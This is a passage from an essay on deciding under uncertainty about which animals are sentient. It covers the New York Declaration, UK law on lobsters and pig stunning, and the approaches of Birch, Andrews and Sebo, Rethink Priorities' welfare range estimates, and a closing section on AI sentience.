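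The declaration's wording suggests that scientists know which parts or processes of the brain generate consciousness, but they don't. Its editors included Koch, a supporter of integrated information theory who looks for consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex, and Panksepp, who looked for felt emotion in much deeper structures. They could agree that parrots have the brain structures or processes needed for consciousness without agreeing on which ones those are. The declaration was therefore an incompletely theorized agreement about the distribution question of which animals are conscious.

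It also included nothing about how to treat animals. The article in The Conversation addressed this, arguing that anyone who hurts a phenomenally conscious animal needs a good justification. It treated painless killing as a separate question.

The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which three philosophers including Birch organised in April 2024, is more cautious about the science and says more about ethics:

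- Mammals and birds have "strong scientific support" for conscious experience.
- For all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including at least octopuses and their relatives, decapods and insects, the evidence indicates "at least a realistic possibility".
- Where there is such a possibility, it is "irresponsible" to ignore it in decisions that affect the animal.

By January 2025, according to Birch, 536 scientists and philosophers had signed.

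The signatories made no claim about what generates consciousness, so the objection to "substrates" doesn't apply. But they put no number on a "realistic possibility", so someone who thinks bees are probably conscious can sign alongside someone who thinks there is one chance in fifty and that this is enough to matter. The declaration also still depends partly on theory. Key, who thinks pain requires a neocortex, can deny that there is any realistic possibility of pain in fish, and answering him requires arguing about the neocortex.

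The number of signatories is hard to interpret, since nobody knows how many people read the text and declined. Birch names LeDoux, Lau and Carruthers among the prominent researchers who remain sceptical about animal consciousness. He notes that some who doubt that fish are sentient depend on the fish-farming industry for money, but he thinks many sceptics have no such stake. He calls himself a reasonable sceptic too.

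Animal advocates complain instead that the declaration doesn't condemn invasive research. The organisers' background notes even list Crook's experiment, in which she injected octopuses with acid, among the evidence. A signatory who runs such experiments can continue if she considers the welfare risks. The declaration therefore requires little of people, though that is no reason to think its claims are false. The organisers also had a reason to ask for little. Benjamin quotes the chairman of the presidential commission on medical ethics, who argued with a colleague that a body with no power except persuasion must be almost unanimous to have any effect. Condemning invasive research would have lost the declaration many of the scientists whose names made it persuasive.

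### How lobsters entered British law

In May 2021 the British government introduced a bill to recognise animals as sentient, but it covered only vertebrates. A parliamentary committee asked the public whether that limit was right. In its evidence, Rethink Priorities reported that 93% of the people it surveyed thought it at least possible that lobsters feel pain, compared with 92% for fish, which the bill already covered.

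The government had also commissioned the review by Birch and colleagues, who scored decapods and cephalopods against eight criteria without choosing a theory of consciousness. When they reported in November, ministers added both groups to the bill, which became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act in April 2022. The Act does not define sentience.

This is the clearest case in which evidence about feeling decided what a law would cover. Lobsters had not become more popular or less profitable between May and November, so neither factor explains the change. But the decision also imposed few obligations. Under the Act, a committee of experts may report on whether ministers have paid proper regard to the effects of a policy on animals' welfare, and the minister responsible has to reply to Parliament. The Act puts no duty on fishermen or cooks, and when the government announced the change, it assured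 the public that there would be no direct effect on shellfish catching or restaurants.

Laws that would restrict people have been slower to change. The Animal Welfare Act of 2006 makes it a crime to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering, but it still excludes decapods and cephalopods, as Crustacean Compassion's 2026 campaign page *Join the #PodSquad* points out. PETA UK's *Tell the Government to Close the Loophole* criticises the 1986 law on animal experiments for excluding decapods.

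Under the 1986 law, a scientist needs a licence to do a painful experiment on a squid but not on a crab. Yet the 2021 reviewers found stronger evidence for true crabs, which met five of the eight criteria, than for squid, which met four. The difference in legal protection is due more to when lawmakers last revised each list than to current beliefs about the animals.

### Live boiling since the Act

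The Animal Law Foundation, a charity, used the recognition of decapods to challenge live boiling without a new law. Regulations from 2015 already forbid causing animals avoidable pain when killing them. The foundation argued that these regulations protect decapods, and that boiling them alive breaks the rules because quicker methods exist. It told Defra that it would go to court if necessary, according to Restaurant Online.

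Defra's December 2025 strategy largely accepted the argument by promising guidance that would "clarify" the existing rules. Newspapers reported this as a ban. The Independent's *Boiling live lobsters to be banned in animal rights reforms* is typical, and FoodNavigator's *Why live boiling crustaceans is set to be banned in the UK* (2026) gave 2030 as the date. But The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans* told chefs that the government had restated its policy without changing the law.

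Guidance matters only if someone applies it. Restaurant Online notes that local councils and inspectors enforce the rules on killing, and campaigners quoted in Plant Based News' *Will The UK Finally Ban Boiling Crabs Alive For Food?* complain that there is no enforcement plan and that cooks still boil crabs. In January 2026, the Shellfish Association of Great Britain was waiting for the guidance before updating its own advice. In July, The Animal Law Foundation and its allies wrote to ask the newly elected Welsh government to issue its own guidance. The summary in UK Human Rights Blog still describes the English guidance as a commitment.

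The strategy promised less for lobsters before slaughter. Fish Farmer's *England announces intention to improve farmed fish welfare* lists its other promises, which were to gather more evidence on how traders move live decapods and cephalopods and on how to protect decapods' welfare in the supply chain. Better evidence may be necessary, since a rule about tanks and lorries needs more detail than a rule against boiling. Such a rule would also affect every dealer, whereas a restaurant can stop boiling lobsters alive by learning to kill them with a knife.

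Recognizing lobsters as sentient in 2022 cost nobody anything, but it later supported an argument against boiling them alive, which could cost restaurants money. Once ministers had accepted that lobsters are sentient, they could hardly defend the practice by doubting that it hurts.

Switzerland's animal welfare law lets the government decide which invertebrates to protect but requires it to be guided by scientific findings about their capacity to feel. The government chose cephalopods and decapods. Since March 2018, Swiss cooks have had to stun a lobster before boiling it, either with electricity or by destroying its brain mechanically, and traders may not transport live lobsters on ice.

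Switzerland also used evidence about feeling to choose which animals to protect, but it has no coast and no lobster fishermen to object. The Shellfish Association lists only four countries with nationwide controls on the treatment of crustaceans: Switzerland, Austria, Norway and New Zealand. The first two are landlocked, but the other two have fishing industries, so having one doesn't make such rules impossible. However, New Zealand sends most of its rock lobsters live to China, where New Zealand's rules on killing don't apply.

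New York City may be next. IBTimes UK's *NYC Lawmakers Move To Ban Restaurants From Throwing Live Lobsters and Crabs* (2026) reports that a council bill introduced in November would fine restaurants up to $100 for repeated violations, which a busy seafood restaurant could treat as a minor expense. The sponsors cite research on pain, but they can't use it to work out how large the fine should be.

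### Pigs and carbon dioxide

The influence of cost is easier to see where nobody disputes that the animals suffer. British slaughterhouses stun about 90% of pigs with carbon dioxide. The pigs gasp and try to escape, and they suffer pain, fear and breathlessness for around 30 seconds before they begin to lose consciousness, according to the Humane Slaughter Association's *HSA welcomes UK Government consultation on ban to end CO₂ stunning* (2026). Researchers showed more than thirty years ago that pigs strongly avoid the gas but mind argon much less. In 2003 the Farm Animal Welfare Council, which drew up the Five Freedoms, called for the practice to end within five years.

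On 26 October 2026, the government proposed a ban on stunning pigs with carbon dioxide. Defra's *Consultation on Carbon Dioxide Stunning of Pigs* says that the evidence of "significant pain, suffering and distress" is well known, and that the industry needs time to convert its equipment and remain viable. Defra estimates that the change would add about 87p to the cost of slaughtering each pig, or a tenth of a penny per sausage. Slaughterhouses gas roughly ten million pigs a year, so the total would be less than £9 million a year.

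Neither the hard problem nor doubt about whether pigs feel explains the 23 years between the council's advice and the proposal. New evidence played some part, since Defra now says it is clear that inert gases would greatly reduce the suffering. Equipment that works in a laboratory also may not work on a slaughter line. But the council thought five years would be enough. Lobsters went from no recognition to an official statement against boiling in about four years, although the evidence that they feel was far weaker. In their case, the expense of compliance fell mainly on kitchens.

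The remaining decision about the pigs is a compromise in Benjamin's sense, in which people accept a rule that none of them thinks ideal and keep their own opinions. His example is the committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock that advised the British government on embryo research in 1984. Some people thought an embryo had the status of an adult, others thought it had much less, and most of the committee agreed to allow research for 14 days after fertilisation. Defra is similarly choosing whether to give slaughterhouses two or three years to make the change. The Humane Slaughter Association wants it as soon as possible, and the pork industry has an interest in more time. Defra estimates that the third year would mean gassing another ten million pigs.

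## Deciding under uncertainty about which animals feel

There is little doubt that pigs suffer in carbon dioxide, so Defra could move directly to considering what it would cost to stop using it. People disagree about whether shrimps, insects and some fish suffer at all, but they still have to decide how to treat them. Jonathan Birch, Kristin Andrews and Jeff Sebo, the three philosophers who organised the New York Declaration, have each proposed a different approach to use in the meantime.

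### Sentience candidates

*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch 2024) starts from a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, which Birch thinks every reasonable moral view includes. He counts suffering as gratuitous if nobody could defend the activity that causes it, or if the people responsible did not take proportionate precautions. Utilitarians accept the duty because suffering is bad, and followers of Kant can accept it as a duty to themselves, so it is another of Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements.

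The duty needs a rule for animals that might be sentient. If everyone acted on their own opinion, a cook who thinks crabs feel nothing could boil them alive, while a cook who disagreed could not. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, suggests asking whether such an animal is a "sentience candidate" instead of whether it is sentient. An animal is a candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to identify risks to the animal's welfare and design precautions. Under this rule, a cook who boils crabs without looking into the evidence is negligent if the crabs suffer, and one who knows the evidence and does nothing is reckless, whatever either believes about crabs.

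To say which possibilities are realistic, Birch lists five views about what sentience requires, from the least to the most inclusive:

- brain mechanisms that only primates have
- mechanisms that only the neocortex of mammals has
- a neocortex, or another structure that does the same job, as in birds
- certain structures in the midbrain, which all vertebrates have
- those midbrain structures, or something that does the same job in an invertebrate

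He thinks scientists can agree that practical decisions should take all five of these views into account, though he doesn't expect them to agree on one. He thinks they can also agree to exclude more extreme views, such as the view that feeling requires language or that a spinal cord can feel by itself. Courts already exclude some views in this way when they refuse to consider whether a brain-dead patient still feels. Under this scheme, Key could still think that pain requires a neocortex. He would only have to grant that the midbrain might be enough, and fish would then be candidates.

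Theories of consciousness therefore still determine which animals are candidates, although nobody has to choose between the theories. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, ask why Birch treats midbrain theories as credible but dismisses the idea of feeling in plants and bacteria as speculation, when some scientists defend that idea too. Birch answers that midbrain theories have more evidence, but someone has to judge how much is enough. Adult insects are candidates because they have a central complex, a brain region that may do the midbrain's job, but larvae are not because theirs is not fully developed. Birch admits that another panel of experts could easily decide differently.

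Birch's candidates include all adult vertebrates, adult insects, octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and the group of decapods that contains crabs, lobsters and crayfish. He calls penaeid shrimps, spiders, snails and nematode worms "investigation priorities", meaning that people's activities affect them and that more research could plausibly make them candidates. The 2021 review had advised protecting farmed shrimps along with all other decapods. He now thinks that where the evidence is too thin to guide precautions, we should urgently gather more.

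A shrimp company might then prefer that nobody did the research. Birch's partial answer is to require a licence from any company that farms candidates or investigation priorities for which no welfare rules exist. To get one, the company would have to sign a code of good practice and, where necessary, pay for the research behind it.

### What is proportionate, and who decides

Other philosophers have proposed that people should reduce animal suffering as far as is reasonably possible. Birch thinks this asks for more than people agree on, because it is always reasonably possible to give up fishing, or driving, which injures many animals, but there is no consensus that people must do either. He asks only for precautions that do enough about the risk, given how bad the suffering might be and how good the reasons are for the activity that causes it.

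Birch doesn't want experts to judge which precautions are enough, because they would have to use their own values. When British scientific advisers recommended closing schools in March 2020, he says, they implicitly judged that the harm to children mattered less than a shortage of intensive-care beds, and no democratic process had examined that judgement. He would leave such judgements to citizens' panels of at least 150 people, chosen to resemble the population. Panel members would discuss the question in groups of 10 to 25. Scientists would tell them which animals are candidates and how much each measure would reduce the risk, and Parliament would still make the final decision.

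The panel would test whether each proposed measure is permissible in principle, reduces the risk enough, imposes no more burden than is reasonably necessary, and is consistent with how people treat other risks. A rule that cooks must stun lobsters before boiling them would probably pass. It doesn't suspend anyone's basic rights, removes much of the risk, requires only some equipment or training, and resembles the rules for other animals. A ban on eating lobster would protect lobsters more, but a panel that thought stunning was enough would have to reject the ban as unnecessary. Birch thinks a ban on boiling lobsters without stunning them would be proportionate. He thinks the same of a ban on octopus farming, because he doubts that farms could ever treat octopuses acceptably.

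Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that nearly everything depends on what is proportionate, and that Birch leaves this to a panel of ordinary citizens. The critics expect the citizens to protect established human interests, and doubt that a panel would have time to master the science or that a country could run enough panels. Caution doesn't settle the matter either, since it could justify restricting fishing on suggestive evidence, to avoid hurting fish, or waiting for strong evidence, to avoid harming fishermen. Birch argues that treating a feeling creature as an object usually does more harm than the opposite mistake. His critics reply that nobody can compare the two harms without knowing how many animals feel and how much, which is the question in dispute.

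Birch would let panels include people who speak for animals but wouldn't require it, because he wants the public to trust the results. That may well leave animals underrepresented. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong concede, though, that the obvious alternatives are also unappealing: letting politicians or scientists decide alone, holding a referendum, or having nobody decide. The last option can be slow, as the case of the pigs shows.

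### Assuming that all animals are conscious

Andrews argues in *All Animals are Conscious* (2022) that scientists should stop asking which animals are conscious, at least for now. She developed this view in a 2024 article, which she summarises in *New paper in Mind & Language*. Her argument starts from *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 nerve cells. Researchers can find some markers of consciousness even in this worm. They must then accept that it is conscious, reject those markers, or stop using markers to find out which animals are conscious.

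Andrews would stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. She thinks only a secure theory of consciousness can show that, and that scientists will reach one sooner if they assume all animals are conscious and study how their consciousness differs. Closer To Truth quotes her comparison with the search for life on other planets. Biologists know of only one origin of life, and people who study only human consciousness can't tell which of its features are essential and which are accidents of human evolution. But in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, she says that further study might show that some species are not conscious after all.

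This could be a good way to do research, but the fact that an assumption leads to interesting experiments is not evidence that it is true. A government could hardly cite it as a reason to protect sponges, which have no nerve cells. The assumption also concerns consciousness, not sentience. Even if all animals were conscious, we would still not know whether anything feels good or bad to a worm.

Sebo (2026), in *Everything and nothing is conscious*, argues that people need different assumptions for different jobs:

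| Purpose | What a good assumption does | What it will tend to look like |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific theory | Reflects the current evidence | Fairly cautious, preferably a probability |
| Scientific practice | Leads to progress in research | Changes with the project, often inclusive |
| Ethical theory | Balances the risk of ignoring real suffering against the risk of protecting things that feel nothing | Inclusive |
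| Ethical practice | Improves what people actually do | Simple and moderate, often less inclusive |

A biologist could therefore, without contradicting herself, assume in her experiments that snails are conscious, put the chance at 25% when a journalist asks, and support a law that covers only vertebrates and octopuses because it can pass this year. For everyday use, Sebo considers a rough scale that gives mammals a 90% chance of consciousness, birds 80%, other vertebrates 70%, cephalopods and decapods 60%, and other invertebrates 50%. He offers these figures as an example of a rule that ordinary people might manage to apply, not as accurate estimates.

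Sebo worries that the distinctions will get lost, as they did when a Quanta headline presented the New York Declaration's "realistic possibility" of insect consciousness as a fact. His advice on scientific theory also leaves a wide choice of starting probabilities. For creatures that resemble known conscious ones, he suggests starting from 25%, 50% or 75% instead of nearly zero. Someone who starts at 75% takes a possible harm three times as seriously as someone who starts at 25%, before either has looked at any experiments on the animal.

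### Multiplying the chance of feeling by the numbers

Sebo describes two ethical approaches to uncertainty about whether an animal is conscious. One is to take precautions as if it were conscious whenever wrongly ignoring it would be worse than wrongly protecting it. The other is to give the animal moral weight in proportion to the probability that it is conscious. Under the second approach, if there is a one in ten chance that ants are conscious, and a conscious ant could suffer a tenth as much as a person, then the worst pain an ant seems to feel should count about a hundredth as much as the worst pain a person seems to feel.

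When many animals are involved, the calculation has four factors:

expected suffering = probability of sentience × number of animals × intensity × duration

Intensity here means how strongly the animal would suffer if it is sentient, compared with a human. Suppose a charity can spare either 1,000 pigs or 100,000 shrimps an equally long period of bad treatment, for the same money. These figures are invented:

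| | Pigs | Shrimps |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Probability of sentience | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Intensity if sentient | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Product | 475 | 600 |

If the probability that shrimps are sentient is 0.2, the charity should help the shrimps. But if it is 0.1, the product for shrimps falls to 300 and the charity should help the pigs. The choice changes at a probability of about 0.16, and no existing experiment can distinguish 0.1 from 0.2.

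The charity can act without settling which theory of consciousness is right, but its estimate of the probability that shrimps feel depends partly on how likely it thinks each theory is. It might have reached 0.2 by giving a 40% chance to theories on which an invertebrate brain can support feeling, and a 50% chance that a shrimp's brain can do so if one of those theories is right. Someone who gives those theories only 20%, but keeps the 50%, will get 0.1. The two could agree about every experiment on shrimps and about the ethics, and still help different animals because they disagree about the nature of consciousness.

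The exact probability that shrimps feel matters less when the choice isn't close. If the same money would spare a million shrimps, sparing them would be the better choice unless that probability were below about 1.6%. A person could then strongly doubt that shrimps feel and still know what to do, provided she accepts the moral premise that small amounts of suffering in different animals add up.

### How Rethink Priorities estimated welfare ranges

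Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* gives intensity figures for eleven farmed species. A welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst an animal's life can be at a given moment, and the researchers express it as a fraction of the human range. They assume that welfare consists only of good and bad experiences, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally in any species. Kagan, who thinks status multiplies the importance of pain, would reject the second assumption.

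No instrument measures how intense an animal's pain is, so the researchers looked for abilities that might correlate with intensity. On some theories, feelings represent how good or bad something is, and on others they help animals compare options or learn. The researchers therefore reviewed evidence for more than 90 traits connected with thinking, decision-making and emotion, and contractors judged how likely each species was to have each trait.

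Duffy explains in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* how those judgements became numbers. She ran 10,000 simulations for each species. A judgement of "likely yes" gave the animal a 75% to 100% chance of having the trait in each run, and "unknown" gave it no chance. Traits that the team was confident about counted five times as much as others. She added up each animal's score and compared it with the score of a human who has every trait. She did this with several different models, which she weighted equally. She also allowed a 28% chance that animals whose eyes can follow a faster flicker have more experience per second, so some estimates exceed the human range. Finally, she multiplied the result by the probability that the species is sentient.

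| Species | Middle estimate (median) | Low estimate (5th percentile) | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 | 0.869 |
| Shrimps | 0.031 | 0 | 1.149 |

The figure for chickens compares how good or bad experiences can get at a moment. It leaves out how long each animal lives, so it doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. These figures already include the probability of sentience, so putting them straight into the four-factor sum would count that doubt twice. In the invented example, 0.5 and 0.03 are intensities before any such discount.

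Rethink Priorities gives a hypothetical example of how to use a welfare range. Suppose a hen's range is 10% of a human's, and that a year in a cage puts her halfway between neutral and the worst welfare she can experience, while a year in a cage-free barn puts her only a quarter of the way there. Moving her to the barn improves her welfare by a quarter of the bad part of her range. If the good and bad parts of each range are equal, this is worth 2.5% of a year of healthy human life. But if hens can feel nine times as bad as they can feel good, and humans never fall below neutral, the same move is worth nine times as much.

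The estimates for shrimps run from zero to more than a human's range, so the choice of average matters. In Duffy's slightly different set of results, the median for shrimps is 0.029 but the mean is 0.19, because a few estimates are very high. Sparing 100,000 shrimps is worth about six times as much as sparing 1,000 pigs by the medians, but about 39 times as much by the means, which expected-value reasoning normally uses.

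### Guesses inside the numbers

Rethink Priorities had been reluctant to publish probabilities of sentience. After a year of work on invertebrates, its four researchers disagreed about whether to give any, and in 2019 they settled for an unofficial opinion piece, *Estimating Invertebrate Sentience*, in which each explained their own position. Marcus Davis and Peter Hurford gave personal probabilities, Davis to make his reasoning transparent and Hurford to make disagreements more precise. Daniela Waldhorn instead sorted species into verbal categories from "very probably yes" to "very probably no".

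Jason Schukraft gave no estimates and offered three reasons:

- A figure for one species of fruit fly says little about insects in general, and is of little use without a figure for how much an insect's experience matters.
- Readers would remember the number and forget the qualifications, since "caveats don't fit into spreadsheets".
- Biologists, whose help the researchers needed, might think the work was not rigorous.

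Davis partly agreed. He called it "probably foolhardy" to put his single best guesses into a cost-effectiveness calculation.

Duffy later built the official model's initial probabilities from those guesses, using Davis's and Hurford's figures and converting Waldhorn's categories into numerical ranges. She then adjusted the probabilities according to how many relevant traits each species has, compared with unconscious processes in humans. This moved the median from 0.311 to 0.308 for crabs and from 0.406 to 0.422 for bees. Duffy acknowledges that the setting that kept the adjustments small was somewhat arbitrary. Salmon and carp were not in the 2019 piece, so their estimates started from the figures for crabs, and shrimps kept the crabs' starting figures.

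This supports the objection that the numbers look better founded than they are. The figures for pigs are better supported, since the adjustment raised their median from 0.864 to 0.973, but the figures for crabs, bees and shrimps are close to three people's opinions. Rethink Priorities says its results are placeholders. It also says it finds one of them implausible, that bees have a wider welfare range than salmon, but it left that result alone because it had no principled way to correct it.

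The best reply is that people who refuse to use numbers are also guessing. A charity that spends all its money on pigs has in effect assumed that shrimps matter very little, but nobody can check that assumption if the charity never wrote it down. Duffy's assumptions are stated, so anyone can change one and run the model again. Birch wants experts to be honest about uncertainty without being so precise. They would tell panels how confident they are, using agreed words for ranges of probability. These words need to be chosen carefully, and Birch thinks the scale used by British officials sets the threshold for a "realistic possibility" far too high, at around 40%.

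### Swamped by insects

Even if each animal gets very little weight, the total can be enormous. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put the number of insects at about ten billion billion. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for good and bad experiences, insects together have as much capacity as ten trillion people, more than a thousand times the number alive. Insect welfare might then be humanity's highest priority. Even if there is only a 10% chance that insects have this much capacity, their expected total is still about a hundred times that of all living humans.

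Ignoring very small probabilities might exclude bacteria from moral concern, but it wouldn't exclude insects. Sebo reports that philosophers who would ignore such probabilities set the threshold somewhere between one in ten quadrillion and one in ten thousand, and hardly anyone who has read the bee experiments would put the chance that insects feel below one in ten thousand.

According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's review of his work, Sebo accepts in principle that large numbers of small animals could outweigh humans, but he gives practical reasons to keep putting people first for now. People know better how to help one another, they have special duties to those close to them, and nobody knows whether a typical insect's life is good or bad on balance. He recommends starting with changes that benefit both humans and animals, such as ending factory farming. The reviewers find his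 position too convenient. They say that if the interests of insects really outweigh ours so heavily, it is odd to conclude that people should prioritise themselves only slightly less.

Birch refuses to measure the well-being of different species on a single scale. He asks whether a year of a dog's well-being is worth the same as a human's or seven times as much, and says there is no good reason to favour any particular rule. Without a common scale, well-being can't be added up across species, so people can't be required to sacrifice themselves for ants because of a total. But people still have to choose between helping pigs and helping shrimps, and a panel without a scale will probably favour the animals its members find easier to care about. Under Birch's test of consistency, they would at least have to defend that preference with evidence.

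Another reply is to treat the conclusion as proof that one of the premises is wrong. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong take no side on this reply. Like Arrhenius's theorems, it leaves open which premise to give up. A person can reject the sum for ten billion billion insects and still trust it for a choice between two farms, but she should be able to say what changes between the two cases.

### Asking about pleasure and pain first

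All these methods need some estimate of whether a creature is conscious. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) proposes a way to avoid that question for AI. McClelland thinks scientists are unlikely to find out whether an AI system is conscious, because of the hard problem. But they can ask whether it has states that *would* be pleasant or painful if it were conscious. If it has none, it can't be sentient, whether or not it is conscious.

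He compares this with asking whether sharks experience colour. Sharks lack the eye cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can know that they don't experience colour without deciding whether they are conscious. The method can only rule experiences out. If sharks did have colour vision, it would still be an open question whether they experienced colours, and an AI system with the relevant states might likewise feel nothing.

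McClelland therefore recommends not building systems that have such states. Taking precautions for all of them could mean spending a great deal to protect machines that feel nothing. Not building them might mean giving up useful technology if advanced AI needs such states, but he thinks critics must show that it does. People who think the Vulcan matters would want a stricter test, since a conscious system without pleasure or pain would pass McClelland's.

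One objection is that there is no such thing as an unfelt pleasure or pain, so nobody can look for pleasure or pain without looking for consciousness. McClelland replies that researchers need only identify states that would feel good or bad if they were conscious, whatever they call them in the meantime. Such states must have valence in the functional sense and also meet that condition. They are difficult to identify in machines. Researchers have reported "functional emotions" in one of the chatbot company Anthropic's models, but the model may only be imitating people or playing a character, as a chatbot may be when it talks of toothache.

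The method would settle much less about animals. Nearly every animal seeks some things and avoids others, so a test for functional valence would rule out very few of them, and even a paramecium might pass. A policy of not creating beings whose moral status is uncertain is also simpler for machines, because most of them have not been built yet, while crabs already exist. The policy could still apply to animals that people do not yet farm, and Birch's proposed ban on octopus farming would have much the same effect.
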